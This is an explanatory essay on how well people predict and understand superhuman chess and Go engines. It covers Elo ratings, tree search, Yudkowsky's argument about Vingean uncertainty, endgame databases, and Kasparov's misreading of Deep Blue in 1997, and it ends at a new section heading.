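# How well people anticipate superhuman chess and Go programs

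## What it means to anticipate a stronger player

Computer programs now play chess and Go better than any human. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, in a match in 1997, and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the leading professionals, in 2016. A program that plays or analyses either game is called an engine, and an engine is superhuman if it reliably beats the best human players in games without a handicap. Strong players have commented on engines' moves during games, forecast match results and studied the games afterwards, so there is a good deal of evidence on how well people can anticipate a stronger player.

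Anticipating a stronger player can mean several things. A spectator who is certain that the engine will win may have no idea what it will play next, and a commentator who correctly predicts the next move may misunderstand its purpose. Telling these kinds of anticipation apart takes a little knowledge of the games and of how engines choose moves.

### The two games and their ratings

In chess each side tries to give checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that no legal move can save it. Many games between strong players end in draws. *Practice makes perfect*, an article in the mathematics magazine *Plus*, describes chess as a finite game with no random element, in which both players have complete information. It follows, as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, explained in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), that from any position either White can force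 a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. He added that there is no practical way to find out which is true of a given position. Every position still has a correct answer, which players and engines approximate.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures an enemy group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, by any margin. White receives a few points for moving second, usually including a half point to prevent ties. When two players differ in strength, the weaker one can place handicap stones on the board before the game starts. Handicaps are useful for measuring engines, because a professional's losing every even game to a program shows only that the program is stronger. If the professional wins about half the games with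 three handicap stones, the program is about three stones stronger.

Chess expresses strength in Elo ratings, named after the physics professor and chess master Árpád Élő. As ChessBase's *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* explains, the system predicts the results of games between rated players and then adds or deducts points when a player does better or worse than predicted. In the common version of the formula, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score

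1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives just under 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. The formula takes no account of which moves anyone plays. It is a device for forecasting results from earlier results, and a person who has never learned how the pieces move can use it.

### How an engine chooses a move

Before choosing a move, an engine looks ahead through a branching set of possible moves and replies, a procedure called tree search. *How Many Moves Ahead?* (2010), a blog post, gives an average of about 40 possible moves per chess position, so two moves by each side lead to some 2.5 million positions. In Go, the first four stones can be placed on an empty board in about 16.7 billion sequences. No engine can follow every branch to the end of the game, so each must evaluate the positions where its search stops. Human players have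 the same problem. The post reports that the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, then 19, said he could sometimes look as far as 20 moves ahead but that the hard part was judging the resulting position.

Suppose a chess engine is evaluating a move in which White takes a pawn with a bishop. One move deep, the capture looks good because White has gained a pawn. A move deeper, Black pushes another pawn and traps the bishop, so the capture's value drops sharply. Deeper still, White breaks through on the other side of the board while Black spends two moves collecting the bishop, and the value rises again. At every level, the search assumes that each side picks the move that is best for itself, and it carries the values from the ends of the branches back to the moves available now. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who builds statistical models of chess players, describes the engine Rybka's search routine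 in *When Is a Law Natural* (2012). Rybka searches in rounds, each one move deeper than the last. After each round it has a value for every legal move in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and it keeps the moves sorted by value so that it can drop inferior ones early.

Older chess engines scored positions using rules that programmers wrote and tuned, such as how many points to give for a knight or a safe king. AlphaGo and the programs that followed it use neural networks, which are large adjustable formulas fitted to examples. A policy network gives each legal move a probability of being played, and a value network estimates who will win from the position. The search starts from the current position and follows moves that have high policy probabilities or have done well so far. When it reaches a new position, the program uses the value network's estimate to update the average value of every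 move on the path. After thousands of passes, the engine generally plays the move that the search has visited most.

The networks can learn from human games or from self-play, in which a program plays against itself. Each self-play game yields positions, the moves the search favoured in them, and a result. Training adjusts the policy network to predict those moves and the value network to predict the results. The improved networks then guide the search in the next batch of games.

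Many engines display their evaluation as a win probability, which describes what tends to happen when play continues at the engine's own level. If a figure of 70% is accurate, the favoured side would win about 70% of games played from that position between copies of the engine. Shannon's point implies that the position itself cannot be 70% won. A human who took over the favoured side might do far worse. If White can win only by finding eleven exact moves in a row, the display might read 95%, yet a club player would probably lose. In Go, a win probability also doesn't measure the margin, since a half-point win counts as much as a large one, and a program that maximises only this probability may give up points when it is well ahead. The number also comes without reasons, so an onlooker who sees a move raise the estimate from 55% to 60% must work out why.

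### Four abilities and how to test them

Move prediction is naming in advance the move a player or engine will choose. To test it, a tester shows someone a position without the continuation and asks for the next move. The crudest score is the number of correct predictions. It is better to ask for a probability on every legal move, because a person who gave the actual move 30% anticipated it better than one who gave it 1%, even if both thought another move was more likely.

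In his essay *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, explains two ways to check probabilities: calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if the moves given a 10% chance occur about one time in ten. Someone who knows nothing about chess can be perfectly calibrated by assigning a probability of 1/37 to each of 37 legal moves. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate what happens from what does not. On a ten-question quiz, someone who claims 90% confidence in each answer and gets nine right is as well calibrated as someone who claims 80% and gets eight right, but has shown more knowledge.

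Outcome prediction means saying in advance who will win, without knowing the moves. The evidence includes forecasts published before a match, betting odds and Elo expectations, which can also be judged on calibration and discrimination. A single match is a weak test, because a forecaster who gave the loser a 40% chance has not made much of a mistake.

Judging a move after it has been played is a separate skill, since the difficult part, finding the move, is already done. An experimenter can show experts a move, ask whether it is strong, weak or a blunder, and compare their answers with deep engine analysis. The experts must not know who played the move, because anyone told that a superhuman engine chose it has good reason to call it strong without looking at the board.

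After-the-fact understanding means grasping why a move is good once it is known. Players show it by using the idea correctly in new positions. A fluent explanation is not enough, because people can give a plausible reason for nearly any move that a strong engine has approved. The test needs new positions where the idea works and similar-looking ones where it fails, because a player who has only memorised the move will go wrong in the second kind. It also needs a measurement before the lesson or a comparison group, since some players would have found the idea anyway.

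Most of the available figures on move prediction are match rates, the share of moves on which a player's own choice equals the engine's first choice. But choosing a move is a different task from predicting an engine's. Suppose a grandmaster is a pawn ahead and short of time. She exchanges queens to reach a simple ending that she knows how to win, though she expects that an engine would keep the queens on and attack. Her choice counts as a miss even though her prediction was right. A move also counts as a match when a player picks it for a bad reason. For a weak player the two tasks are the same, because the only available guess about a stronger player's move is whatever looks best. An expert who has studied an engine's games for years can also use what she learned from them, so an experiment on anticipation should ask players separately what they would play and what they expect the engine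 to play.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky gives the best-known explanation of why someone can predict the result of a game against a stronger player without being able to predict the moves. If he could predict exactly where a stronger opponent would move on every turn, he would be at least as good a player as that opponent, because he could play whatever move he predicted the opponent would make in his position. As the weaker player, he cannot make such predictions, but he can still predict that he will lose.

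In the companion essay *Belief in Intelligence*, published the next day, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than another grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, and in any position he would guess that either of them would play the best move he himself could see. His belief is still testable, because he assigns more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won. He compares this to a ride to the airport in a strange city. The passenger can't predict the driver's next turn but is confident of arriving, because the passenger knows what the driver wants and believes the driver has enough skill and local knowledge to get there.

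*Expected Creative Surprises* uses a thought experiment to show that predicting a player's moves is different from predicting who will win. Yudkowsky writes down his probabilities for Kasparov's next move in any position, and a computer then plays by drawing moves at random with those probabilities. On every turn his forecast for the computer is the same as his forecast for Kasparov, yet he expects to beat the computer easily and lose badly to Kasparov. If the computer makes a move he thought unlikely, it is probably a blunder, whereas Kasparov has probably seen something that Yudkowsky missed.

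Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, a later article in an online encyclopedia, repeats the exercise with Deep Blue and a random counterpart called RandomBlue, and explains why they differ. (The name honours Vernor Vinge, a novelist who found that he could not write a character much cleverer than himself.) Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest of those it has examined. If it plays a move that an observer thought unlikely, the observer should conclude that the move is better than it looked, because Deep Blue rated it above every alternative, including the observer's favourite. RandomBlue's choice gives no such evidence. The article attributes the whole effect to limited computing power. If a person could work out every continuation from each position, their beliefs about single moves would already determine their belief about the result.

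Unpredictable steps that lead to a predictable end do not prove ability. A reader in the discussion thread *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* objected that a fair coin shows the same pattern, since nobody can predict a single toss but anyone can predict that many tosses will come out close to half heads, and the coin has no skill. But half heads is exactly what chance produces, whereas random moves would almost never beat Kasparov. Skill is needed to explain a predictable result when chance would hardly ever produce it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a weaker player can be unpredictable too. Surprise is therefore a poor gauge of strength for an observer who knows nothing else about the player.

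The argument can make predicting the outcome look easier than it is. Observers are confident that Kasparov will win because they know his record. A new program that has played few public games has no such record, so they may be badly wrong about the result. The inference from surprise is also less reliable, because an odd move by an untested program could be deep or could be a bug.

### What the argument leaves open

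The claim about moves holds only for prediction by a person's own thinking, which is a narrower scope than some retellings suggest. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* includes the qualification "without machine aid", and a reader there asks whether someone could predict Deep Blue's moves by doing all its computations on paper. In principle someone could, but a single move would take many lifetimes, and anyone who did it would be playing as well as Deep Blue. Regan's lecture slides *Four Data Science Curveballs* note that engines on ordinary hardware are now vastly stronger than all human players, so a beginner with a laptop can often predict a champion engine's move by running the same engine.

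The argument also fails where the best play is already known. A competent adult playing noughts and crosses against a perfect player can foresee everything that matters, since no one can play better than the adult does. *Vingean uncertainty* makes this exception for very simple, closed domains, but chess as a whole is far too complex to qualify.

A weaker player can usefully predict many of a stronger player's moves without predicting every move exactly. Yudkowsky, who described himself as playing perhaps two games a year, could still say that Kasparov was more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the king's knight's pawn, and that Kasparov would not allow checkmate on the next move if he could avoid it. A professional can predict far more. The argument is consistent with a weaker player naming the right move half the time, or even nine times in ten, because one wrong move can decide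 a game. If a hypothetical amateur agrees with an engine on 38 moves out of 40, a 95% match rate, but leaves the queen to be captured on one of the other two, the amateur still loses the game.

Weaker players can also predict the kinds of move a stronger player will make. They may learn that a particular engine readily gives up material for an attack, or that it plays safe moves when far ahead, without being able to predict where or when it will next do so.

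Yudkowsky remarks in passing that exact prediction would have to include the opponent's mistakes, which would make it a problem of psychology rather than chess. Someone who has found a type of position that an engine misjudges can predict its move there and profit from it, even while being much the weaker player everywhere else. In such positions, the rule for reading surprises, which is to assume that a strange move is better than it looks, can mislead the observer because it is only as reliable as the engine's play in positions of that type.

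### What a match rate does and does not show

A player who correctly predicts half of an engine's moves can still have almost no chance of predicting a whole game. Suppose a player has a 50% chance of matching each of the engine's moves, and that success on one move is independent of success on the next. The chance of matching ten moves in a row is then 1 in 1,024, and the chance of matching all the moves in a 40-move game is about one in a trillion.

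Independence describes real games poorly because easy moves come in runs. Suppose instead that half of all ten-move stretches consist of nearly automatic moves, each matched 95% of the time, and that the player matches only 5% of moves in the other half. The overall rate is still 50%, but the chance of matching all ten moves in a randomly chosen stretch is now about 30%, and nearly all of that comes from the automatic stretches.

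Automatic moves distort the match rate. Everybody matches the engine when in check with only one legal reply, and nearly everybody does when there is only one sensible way to recapture a piece. Memorised opening moves have the same effect. Two more invented players each play a game of 40 moves, 12 of them forced. The expert matches the engine on half of the 28 free moves and the novice on a quarter. Including the forced moves, the expert matches on 26 moves (65%) and the novice on 19 (47.5%), although the expert matches twice as often on the free moves. If the novice instead plays a game with more checks and captures, in which 24 of the 40 moves are forced, the same ability gives 28 matches, or 70%, which is higher than the expert's rate.

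A raw match rate means little without knowing how hard the engine's moves were to find. Regan therefore computes an expected rate, as he describes in *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017). His model gives every legal move a probability, using the engine's values for the moves and a few numbers that describe the player's skill. If one move is worth far more than the rest, the model gives it a high probability for nearly every player, so finding it counts for little. If several moves are close in value, the expected rate falls, and a player who keeps playing the engine's first choice has done something unusual.

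Ties, by contrast, lower the match rate. An engine may give two moves exactly the same value but must still list one first. A player who chooses the other has made no mistake, but the choice doesn't count as a match. *When Is a Law Natural* explains that in Rybka, a move overtakes another in the list only when its value rises above the other's, so the order of tied moves is left over from earlier rounds of the search. Regan therefore keeps two measures, one of how often the player chose the move listed first and another that also accepts moves of equal value. The list can also change when the engine runs longer or is replaced by a new version, so a match rate applies only to one engine at one setting.

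## 1977 to the 1990s: perfect endgame play that masters could not follow

From the 1970s onwards, programmers computed the exact result of every chess position with certain small sets of pieces and stored it, along with the best move, in a table called an endgame database. An ordinary engine's evaluations are estimates, so the engine may be wrong when a grandmaster disagrees with it, but if a player cannot follow moves from a correct database, the difficulty lies with the player. Grandmasters who tried to beat these databases in endings they thought easy often failed.

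### Building a database backwards from checkmate

A program that builds an endgame database starts from checkmate and works backwards, whereas an engine searches forwards from the position on the board. The German researcher Thomas Ströhlein introduced the technique in 1970. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories used it to build a database for king and queen against king and rook, partly to settle a dispute with the chess master David Levy over whether anyone could build one. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, retells the explanation that Thompson gave him.

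The program first lists every legal position with the four pieces, about 1.9 million in all. It marks with a 0 each position in which one side is already checkmated. From each of these it takes back one move to find the positions where a player can give mate at once, and marks those with a 1. Next it marks with a 2 the positions in which every legal move by the defender leads to a position marked 1. If the defender has any other move, such as a rook check that gains time, the position stays unmarked for now. The program then repeats both steps with higher numbers. It stops when a round adds no new marks, and the positions still unmarked are draws.

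The numbers count half-moves, each a single move by either side. The highest in this ending was 61, so the attacker never needs more than 31 moves to give mate or win the rook. The calculation took half a day on a Bell Laboratories mainframe and marked over 1.7 million positions, about nine in ten of the total.

Each number is calculated from the numbers before it, so none are estimates. To play the ending, the computer looks up the positions it can reach and picks the quickest win or, if it is losing, the slowest loss. A programming error could still make the table wrong, but other programmers can check it by computing it again.

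The database is exact only for play between perfect opponents. Thompson told Friedel that in drawn positions his program would sometimes give up its queen for the rook, because the game was still a draw. Against a person who might blunder, that throws away a good chance of winning. The defence that lasts longest against perfect play also need not be the one that people find hardest to break. Some masters failed to beat the database even though it did not select moves to confuse them.

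### Browne's two games with the queen

Players had long regarded queen against rook as a routine win. Friedel recalls that he and Thompson invited leading players at the New Jersey tournament to try to win it against the computer. The players said it was quite easy, but they repeatedly failed.

The best-known challenger was the grandmaster Walter Browne, who had won the United States championship three times by then. He played against Belle, Thompson's chess machine, which defended with the rook. The newspaper column *Mark Rubery Chess* dates Browne's first attempt to 1978. Chessprogramming wiki's *Thompson's Databases* lists an article on queen against rook from the January 1979 issue of the *Minnesota Chess Journal* and links the article to Browne and Belle. These dates show that the database existed before the early 1980s, when Friedel remembers it being made.

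Under chess's fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. According to Friedel, Browne's starting position was one of only two that need the full 31 moves, so he could waste 19 moves and still win. After 45 moves he agreed to a draw, because he could not checkmate or win the rook in the remaining five. The encyclopedia article *Computer chess* adds that he was still 17 moves from checkmate, though not quite as far from winning the rook.

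Part of the difficulty is that a database doesn't defend the way players are taught to. The side with the rook is usually advised to keep it near the king, because a queen can often check the king and attack a distant rook with the same move. A program that reads its moves from a table sends the rook far away whenever no such double attack works. The attacker has to work out each time whether one exists, and a plan for breaking down a king and rook that stay together is of little use.

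Browne studied the ending and played Belle again a week later. He won the rook on move 50, the last move available to him. *Browne v Belle*, a note on both games by Chess.com member DavidMMIX, attributes the win to repeated zugzwang over the final 16 moves. In zugzwang, a player would be safe if he could pass, but every legal move makes his position worse. In this ending, zugzwang can force the rook to leave a safe square, and the queen can then win it. Browne could choose moves with that aim without knowing the number attached to each position.

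His second game was still a long way from perfect, since no position in this ending requires more than 31 moves. He had learned enough to win without learning to play the database's moves. A match rate would have counted many of his moves as failures, although they only used up some of his spare time.

Friedel tells a similar story about Peter Leko, later one of the world's leading grandmasters, who stayed at his house at the age of 14. Leko was sure he could win with the queen, but failed against the computer. At breakfast he announced that he had found the method while lying in bed in the dark, and he then played the ending flawlessly. This is only an anecdote, but Leko evidently learned something overnight. He had seen the defence and worked out an answer without anyone explaining the database's moves to him. Friedel also once had the two great champions of the period, Anatoly Karpov and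 Garry Kasparov, try the ending on his computer, and neither could win. They were making a hurried attempt in a press room after a tournament round, so their failure is weak evidence of what they could have learned with a night to think.

### Two bishops against a knight

Databases also exposed mistakes in judging moves that had already been played. ChessBase reproduces analysis of a game between Leonid Shamkovich and Heinz Wirthensohn that reached an ending with queens and a pawn. Shamkovich and Pal Benko, both grandmasters, gave one of White's queen moves an exclamation mark, for a strong move. A later annotator checked the position with Belle and changed the mark to two question marks, for a blunder. White had been winning, and only four other moves would have kept the win. This is a single example, but both grandmasters had time to study the position.

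In 1983 Thompson overturned a much older judgement about two bishops against a knight, an endgame he had examined at the suggestion of John Roycroft, an English authority on composed endgames who edited the magazine *EG*. In 1851 the analysts Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published a position in which the king and knight stand close together near a corner, and had concluded that the bishops could not win against it. Every authority since had agreed. Roycroft had shown in 1972 that the bishops could drive the defender out of that corner, but he thought the king and knight could probably set up the same arrangement in another one.

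EG's *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983) reported the database's proof that the bishops win, apart from some exceptional short draws, and that the win can take up to 66 moves without a capture. Roycroft warned readers not to trust computers blindly in unexplored territory, but he found the demonstration convincing.

He worked through ten printed solutions, which also listed the alternative moves that won equally fast, and divided the longest wins into five phases. White first spends 11 or 12 moves freeing his bishops, with almost no variation. Over the next 14 or 15 moves, Black heads for the position of Kling and Horwitz, in one corner or another. White then forces him out with a manoeuvre like the one Roycroft had found in 1972. In the fourth phase, which takes about 23 moves, Black repeatedly seems about to escape but ends up at the edge of the board. In the last dozen moves, White wins the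 knight.

Roycroft could name an aim for most of these phases, such as freeing the bishops or forcing the king out of the corner, but he could describe only how the fourth began and ended. He wrote that its moves appeared in no book and that they showed at times "excruciating slowness and mystery". A player who knows that the king must finish near a corner still doesn't know which bishop to move next. To learn the ending, a player has to find smaller aims within those 23 moves that a person can recognise at the board. Roycroft later tried to learn it from the database and described the attempt in *Expert against Oracle* (1988).

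The fifty-move rule makes the task harder. Browne could waste 19 moves in his ending and still win within the limit, but the longest wins with two bishops exceed it by 16 moves even with perfect play.

### Stiller's wins of more than 200 moves

Thompson then computed the five-piece endings, which Friedel puts at between 212 and 335 million positions each. Lewis Stiller, an American computer scientist, was the first to explore six-piece endings, and in the early 1990s he found wins far longer than any known before. With rook and bishop against two knights, one position requires 223 moves before the first exchange of pieces. With rook and knight against two knights, another requires 243 moves before White captures anything that matters. Analysts had considered both endings drawn. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch novelist and chess writer who published the full solutions, reported that about 95% of the positions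 are wins. That share probably includes many positions where a piece is about to be captured, so it does not mean that the rook's side usually wins when neither side has an immediate advantage.

Stiller's program looked for the shortest route to a capture or exchange that leaves a simpler winning ending, rather than to mate. The difference shows near the end of the line with rook and knight, where White takes a knight at move 243 and mates three moves later, though a rook check would have forced mate one move sooner. In 2000 Thompson and Peter Karrer computed the distance to mate directly and found that the longest win in this ending takes 262 moves. Even with perfect information, the "best" move depends on whether the program minimises the moves to a capture or to mate, but White wins by either calculation.

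The record was later broken. *Rook handling* (2005), a page of Krabbé's online chess diary, reports that Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval had found a win of 290 moves. By 2014, the longest known forced mate took 549 moves.

Krabbé looked at Stiller's lines and judged that a grandmaster would play these endings no better than someone who had learned chess the day before. He found the moves almost frightening because he knew they were correct but could not understand any of them. The pieces circle the board for a hundred moves with no visible progress, and a player shown the positions at move 50 and move 150 could not tell which was closer to the win.

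Krabbé's claim is an observation by a strong player who studied the moves, and nobody had tested grandmasters against beginners. Taken literally, it must be too strong, because a beginner would soon lose a piece to a knight's double attack that a grandmaster would see at once. The closing moves are also familiar. In the line with rook and bishop, the exchange at move 223 leaves rook against knight, and the last ten moves are the mate with king and rook that every club player learns. The claim is much more plausible for the two hundred moves before the exchange, where the player must choose among many safe moves and cannot tell from ordinary chess knowledge which ones make progress.

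### What people could learn

In three books published in 1992, 1994 and 1995, the English grandmaster John Nunn analysed more than twenty of the piece combinations that Thompson had computed. The databases contained only positions, results and moves, so Nunn had to find the patterns himself and explain them in words players could remember.

Rubery gives an example from queen against rook, a position that Nunn described as a "third-rank defence". Black's rook stands on the third rank from the edge of the board and keeps White's king away from Black's. With best play White needs 19 moves to give mate, but a player who knows the pattern doesn't have to memorise the moves. He first forces the rook off that rank, usually by reaching a position where Black would like to pass and cannot. He can then use simpler winning methods that he already knows. Nunn ended the third book confident that analysts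 would keep finding explanations that people could use.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, used the term "human window" for the range of methods that a person can follow. A method falls outside the window if it requires too much memory, as a database does, or too much calculation, as a deep search does. Nobody could memorise the queen-and-rook table, which would take more than five years at a thousand positions a day, and nobody can calculate 61 half-moves ahead. People rely instead on a moderate number of patterns and a little looking ahead, which is enough to win this ending.

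On this view, the length of a win matters less than whether it breaks into stages a player can recognise. The mate with bishop and knight against a lone king can take 33 moves, yet players learn it from textbooks as a sequence of short tasks. The win with two bishops against a knight starts and ends with recognisable tasks, but the 23 moves between them are obscure. In Stiller's endings, nobody had found any stages before the final exchanges.

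However, it is unfair to compare Nunn's success with Krabbé's bafflement. Nunn spent years on endings with at most five pieces, many of which turn up in real games, so players had a reason to buy his books. Krabbé thought that Stiller's endings had never occurred in play and probably never would. The fifty-move rule would also turn their longest wins into draws, so few people had any reason to put the same effort into them.

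Researchers in the 1980s used the name "ultra-complex" for domains in which no effective human concepts exist, or in which experts cannot construct any. A player who cannot follow the moves cannot tell which is the case. A usable set of rules for one of Stiller's endings would prove that concepts for it exist. Decades later, researchers taught grandmasters ideas from the engine AlphaZero to test whether there were such concepts to find. Repeated failure to find rules proves much less, since experts accepted Kling and Horwitz's verdict on the two bishops for 132 years, yet Roycroft had found, without a computer, the manoeuvre that breaks their position.

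## 1997: Kasparov misreads Deep Blue

When Garry Kasparov played IBM's Deep Blue in New York in May 1997, he could not be sure that a move he didn't understand was a good one, as he could have been with a correct endgame database. Deep Blue relied on estimates throughout the game, its program still contained errors, and hardly anyone outside IBM had seen the new version. A strange move could be a fault, the result of a deeper calculation than his own, or, as he came to suspect, a move secretly chosen by a person. By most accounts he guessed wrong twice within a few days, in opposite directions.

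### A search machine with hand-set values

Deep Blue was an older kind of engine, with hand-written scoring rules and no neural networks. Murray Campbell, one of the three IBM computer scientists who designed it, traces its chips back to Belle in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006). Belle was the machine that had frustrated Walter Browne in the queen against rook ending.

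Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed the chips, explains in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999) how the machine divided the work. In a search 12 half-moves deep, one workstation explored the first four, which gave about a thousand positions. Thirty workstations searched four half-moves beyond those positions, and 480 chips searched the last four. The chips also played out any captures still pending at the limit, because a score taken halfway through an exchange of pieces would be misleading. Together they examined about 200 million positions a second, or close to 40 billion for a single move. The software extended the search to about 40 half-moves along lines full of forcing moves. An onlooker therefore could not tell how far ahead Deep Blue had looked, which might be six moves by each side in a quiet position and twenty in a forcing one.

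The scoring rules were in the chips too. Campbell says that the 1997 version could recognise perhaps 8,000 patterns, up from a few thousand the year before, and that the team had to decide how much each was worth and in which positions. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin worked on this full-time from August 1996. He played against the machine every day and sent the team notes on any suspicious move, including moves it had considered but not played. Campbell then had to work out whether the search or the scoring had caused the problem, though sometimes Benjamin had misjudged the position. The team could adjust each pattern's value in software, and Hsu confirms that it did so between games of the 1997 match.

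### What Kasparov believed after 1996

Kasparov had met an earlier Deep Blue in Philadelphia in February 1996. It won the first game, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion at normal tournament speed. Kasparov then won three games and drew two, for a final score of 4–2. The match was level after four games, but Hsu writes that Kasparov had found the machine's weaknesses by then, and he won the last two easily. That version of Deep Blue had been built in a hurry. Its final chips had arrived three weeks before the match, according to Campbell, and programming errors made it crash during play.

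According to Schaeffer and Plaat's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997), most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in the rematch. By the Elo formula, a player expected to score four out of six is about 120 points stronger than the opponent. Even Campbell thought a drawn match was the most likely result, and he still expected one on the morning of the last game, he told Scientific American in *20 Years after Deep Blue*. Deep Blue won 3½–2½. Six games are too few to show that the experts' forecasts were unreasonable, but they had based them on the previous version of Deep Blue. The new version ran about twice as fast and had far more chess knowledge, and Kasparov had none of its games to study.

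Kasparov prepared for Deep Blue as he would have prepared for any computer. In a *Time* article after the match, which Schaeffer and Plaat quote at length, he says he followed the conventional wisdom, which was to avoid early confrontations, manoeuvre slowly, wait for the machine to make positional mistakes and make no tactical mistakes himself. This plan relied on computers taking material when they can, misjudging what a player gets in return for giving it up, and playing aimlessly when pawns block the position. Schaeffer and Plaat add that he refused to believe Deep Blue could be much better than the programs sold in shops. Campbell's team had stopped testing against those programs because they lost too easily for the team to learn anything. C. J. Tan, another member of the team, remarks in IBM's *Deep Blue* that Kasparov had prepared to play a computer, whereas the team had programmed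 Deep Blue to play like a grandmaster.

Kasparov's expectations of Deep Blue were right for one game. On 3 May he gave up a rook for a bishop and a pawn, a trade he expected a computer to misjudge, and won with his advancing pawns.

### Game 1: a rook move with no reason behind it

The first puzzling move came just before the end of that game. Deep Blue, playing Black, had two rooks against a rook and a bishop, but Kasparov had two pawns side by side, each two steps from becoming a queen. Deep Blue's position was lost, though a rook check with 44...Rf5 (Black's 44th move, rook to the square f5) would at least have prolonged the game. Instead it played 44...Rd1, moving the rook to the far end of the board, which did nothing to stop the pawns. Kasparov advanced one of them, and Deep Blue's team resigned.

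Fifteen years later, Campbell told the statistician Nate Silver, who was writing *The Signal and the Noise*, that the machine had been unable to select a move and had picked one at random (Finley 2012, in *Wired*). The forum discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* quotes an earlier account from Hsu's book *Behind Deep Blue* (2002). In Hsu's version, Deep Blue was going to play 44...Rf5, but a bug made it play the other move. The same bug had appeared in a training match against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen, when a smaller version of the machine gave away a pawn. Hsu connected the bug with the program's handling of the clock, and his colleague Joe Hoane fixed it on the night after game 1. The two designers differ on whether the machine had already found a better move, but they agree that the move it played was not chosen for a chess reason.

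Kasparov did not know this. Boyd's *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?* retells Nate Silver's account of that evening, in which Kasparov studied the move with his own chess program and concluded that it showed how deeply Deep Blue was calculating. His conclusion was understandable, because a losing engine should choose the move that holds out longest. If it rejects an obvious check, it must have calculated that the check loses faster. If the check loses only after a great many moves, the engine must have looked further ahead than any program Kasparov knew. This reasoning is sound if the engine is working properly. The game was already lost, so Kasparov could not refute the reasoning by showing that 44...Rd1 had lost it.

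Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess engine Crafty, made a similar inference in the forum discussion. He dismissed the idea that the move was random and, according to another contributor, offered analysis in which 44...Rd1 might have been the best move the machine could find. He withdrew this when he saw the passages from Hsu's book. Kasparov's error that night was hardly foolish, since a specialist could still mistake the move for a deep one about fifteen years later.

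Nate Silver goes further and suggests that the move shook Kasparov's confidence for the rest of the match. Hyatt calls this idle speculation. He had never seen Kasparov say this, and he thought it a stretch to link a strange move in game 1 with a blunder in game 6. The evidence from 1997 mostly supports Hyatt. Schaeffer and Plaat describe an exuberant Kasparov taking questions from the audience after game 1. In *Time*, Kasparov called game 2 decisive and said that it had spoiled his concentration in the later games.

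Campbell also spoke more cautiously than some reports suggest. The Verge Today's *Computer glitch may have led to Deep Blue's historic win over chess champ Kasparov* (2012) quotes him saying that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue". Finley's article also credits him with a stronger line, that Kasparov took the odd play as "a sign of superior intelligence", but Boyd and *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's own website, attribute that line to Nate Silver. It is plausible that Kasparov misread the move, but the claim that this cost him the match is a guess.

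Another problem with the bug explanation is that if Kasparov already believed on the night of 3 May that Deep Blue saw further than any other program, a strong move on 4 May should have surprised him less. He might have believed that the machine could calculate but had no judgement, but in that case the bug explains little of what happened next.

### Game 2: two quiet moves

In the second game Deep Blue had White. After 35 moves the two sides had equal material, but Kasparov's pieces were cramped and his pawns on the left of the board were weak. The obvious plan was 36.Qb6, attacking those pawns with the queen. Albert Silver's ChessBase article *Deep Blue's cheating move* (2015) reproduces notes on the game by John Nunn, the grandmaster who explained Thompson's endgame databases. Nunn says that if White wins two pawns this way, Black gets real chances by pushing a pawn to e4, which opens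 a line for his bishop and lets his queen come to e5.

Deep Blue played 36.axb5, a simple pawn exchange, rather than trying to win the pawns. It followed with 37.Be4, which put a bishop on the square that Black's pawn needed. This left Black without active play, and White could take its time. Nunn observed that most computers, including the commercial programs Fritz and Hiarcs, would have gone for the material. He saw at once why Deep Blue's moves were good, but wondered whether it had declined the material because of very deep analysis or some subtle piece of programming.

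Hyatt prints Deep Blue's log entry for move 37, in which the scores are probably in hundredths of a pawn. At search depths nine and ten, Deep Blue preferred 37.Qb6, scoring it at 53 and then 55. At depth eleven, the score for 37.Qb6 dropped to 32, and 37.Be4 scored 37. Time ran out shortly afterwards, and Deep Blue played 37.Be4. In *Time*, Kasparov described Deep Blue as refusing a decisive short-term advantage and "showing a very human sense of danger", but the log shows that it preferred the bishop move by a twentieth of a pawn.

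Hyatt denies that there was any short-term advantage to refuse. He ran Crafty on the same position, and at first it also chose the queen move. A deeper search showed that the move won nothing lasting, and Crafty switched to 37.Be4 after about half a minute. Hyatt thinks Kasparov miscalculated and then mistook the machine's better calculation for wisdom. His argument holds only for move 37. One move earlier, invading with the queen could have won two pawns, and the log entry Hyatt prints does not cover that decision.

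Schaeffer and Plaat also attribute 37.Be4 to a late drop in the score of the queen move, but they say Deep Blue spent roughly 15 minutes on it. The counter in the log stops at 199, which would be a little over three minutes if it counts seconds. The log is better evidence on timing because Deep Blue wrote it during the game.

Later engines took longer to match Deep Blue's choice at move 36. Mader reported in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5* (2006) that Fritz 9 had not chosen the pawn exchange after a full day of analysis, nor Deep Shredder 9 after two days. By 2015, Albert Silver found that Komodo 8, Stockfish 6 and Houdini 4 all chose it. But Komodo gave White about the same advantage after the queen move 36.Qb6 if 37.Be4 came next, and it found a win for White in the line where White takes the first pawn, provided the queen doesn't take the second. The exchange was strong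 but not the only good move, and the position did not require the restraint that so impressed Kasparov.

### The accusation

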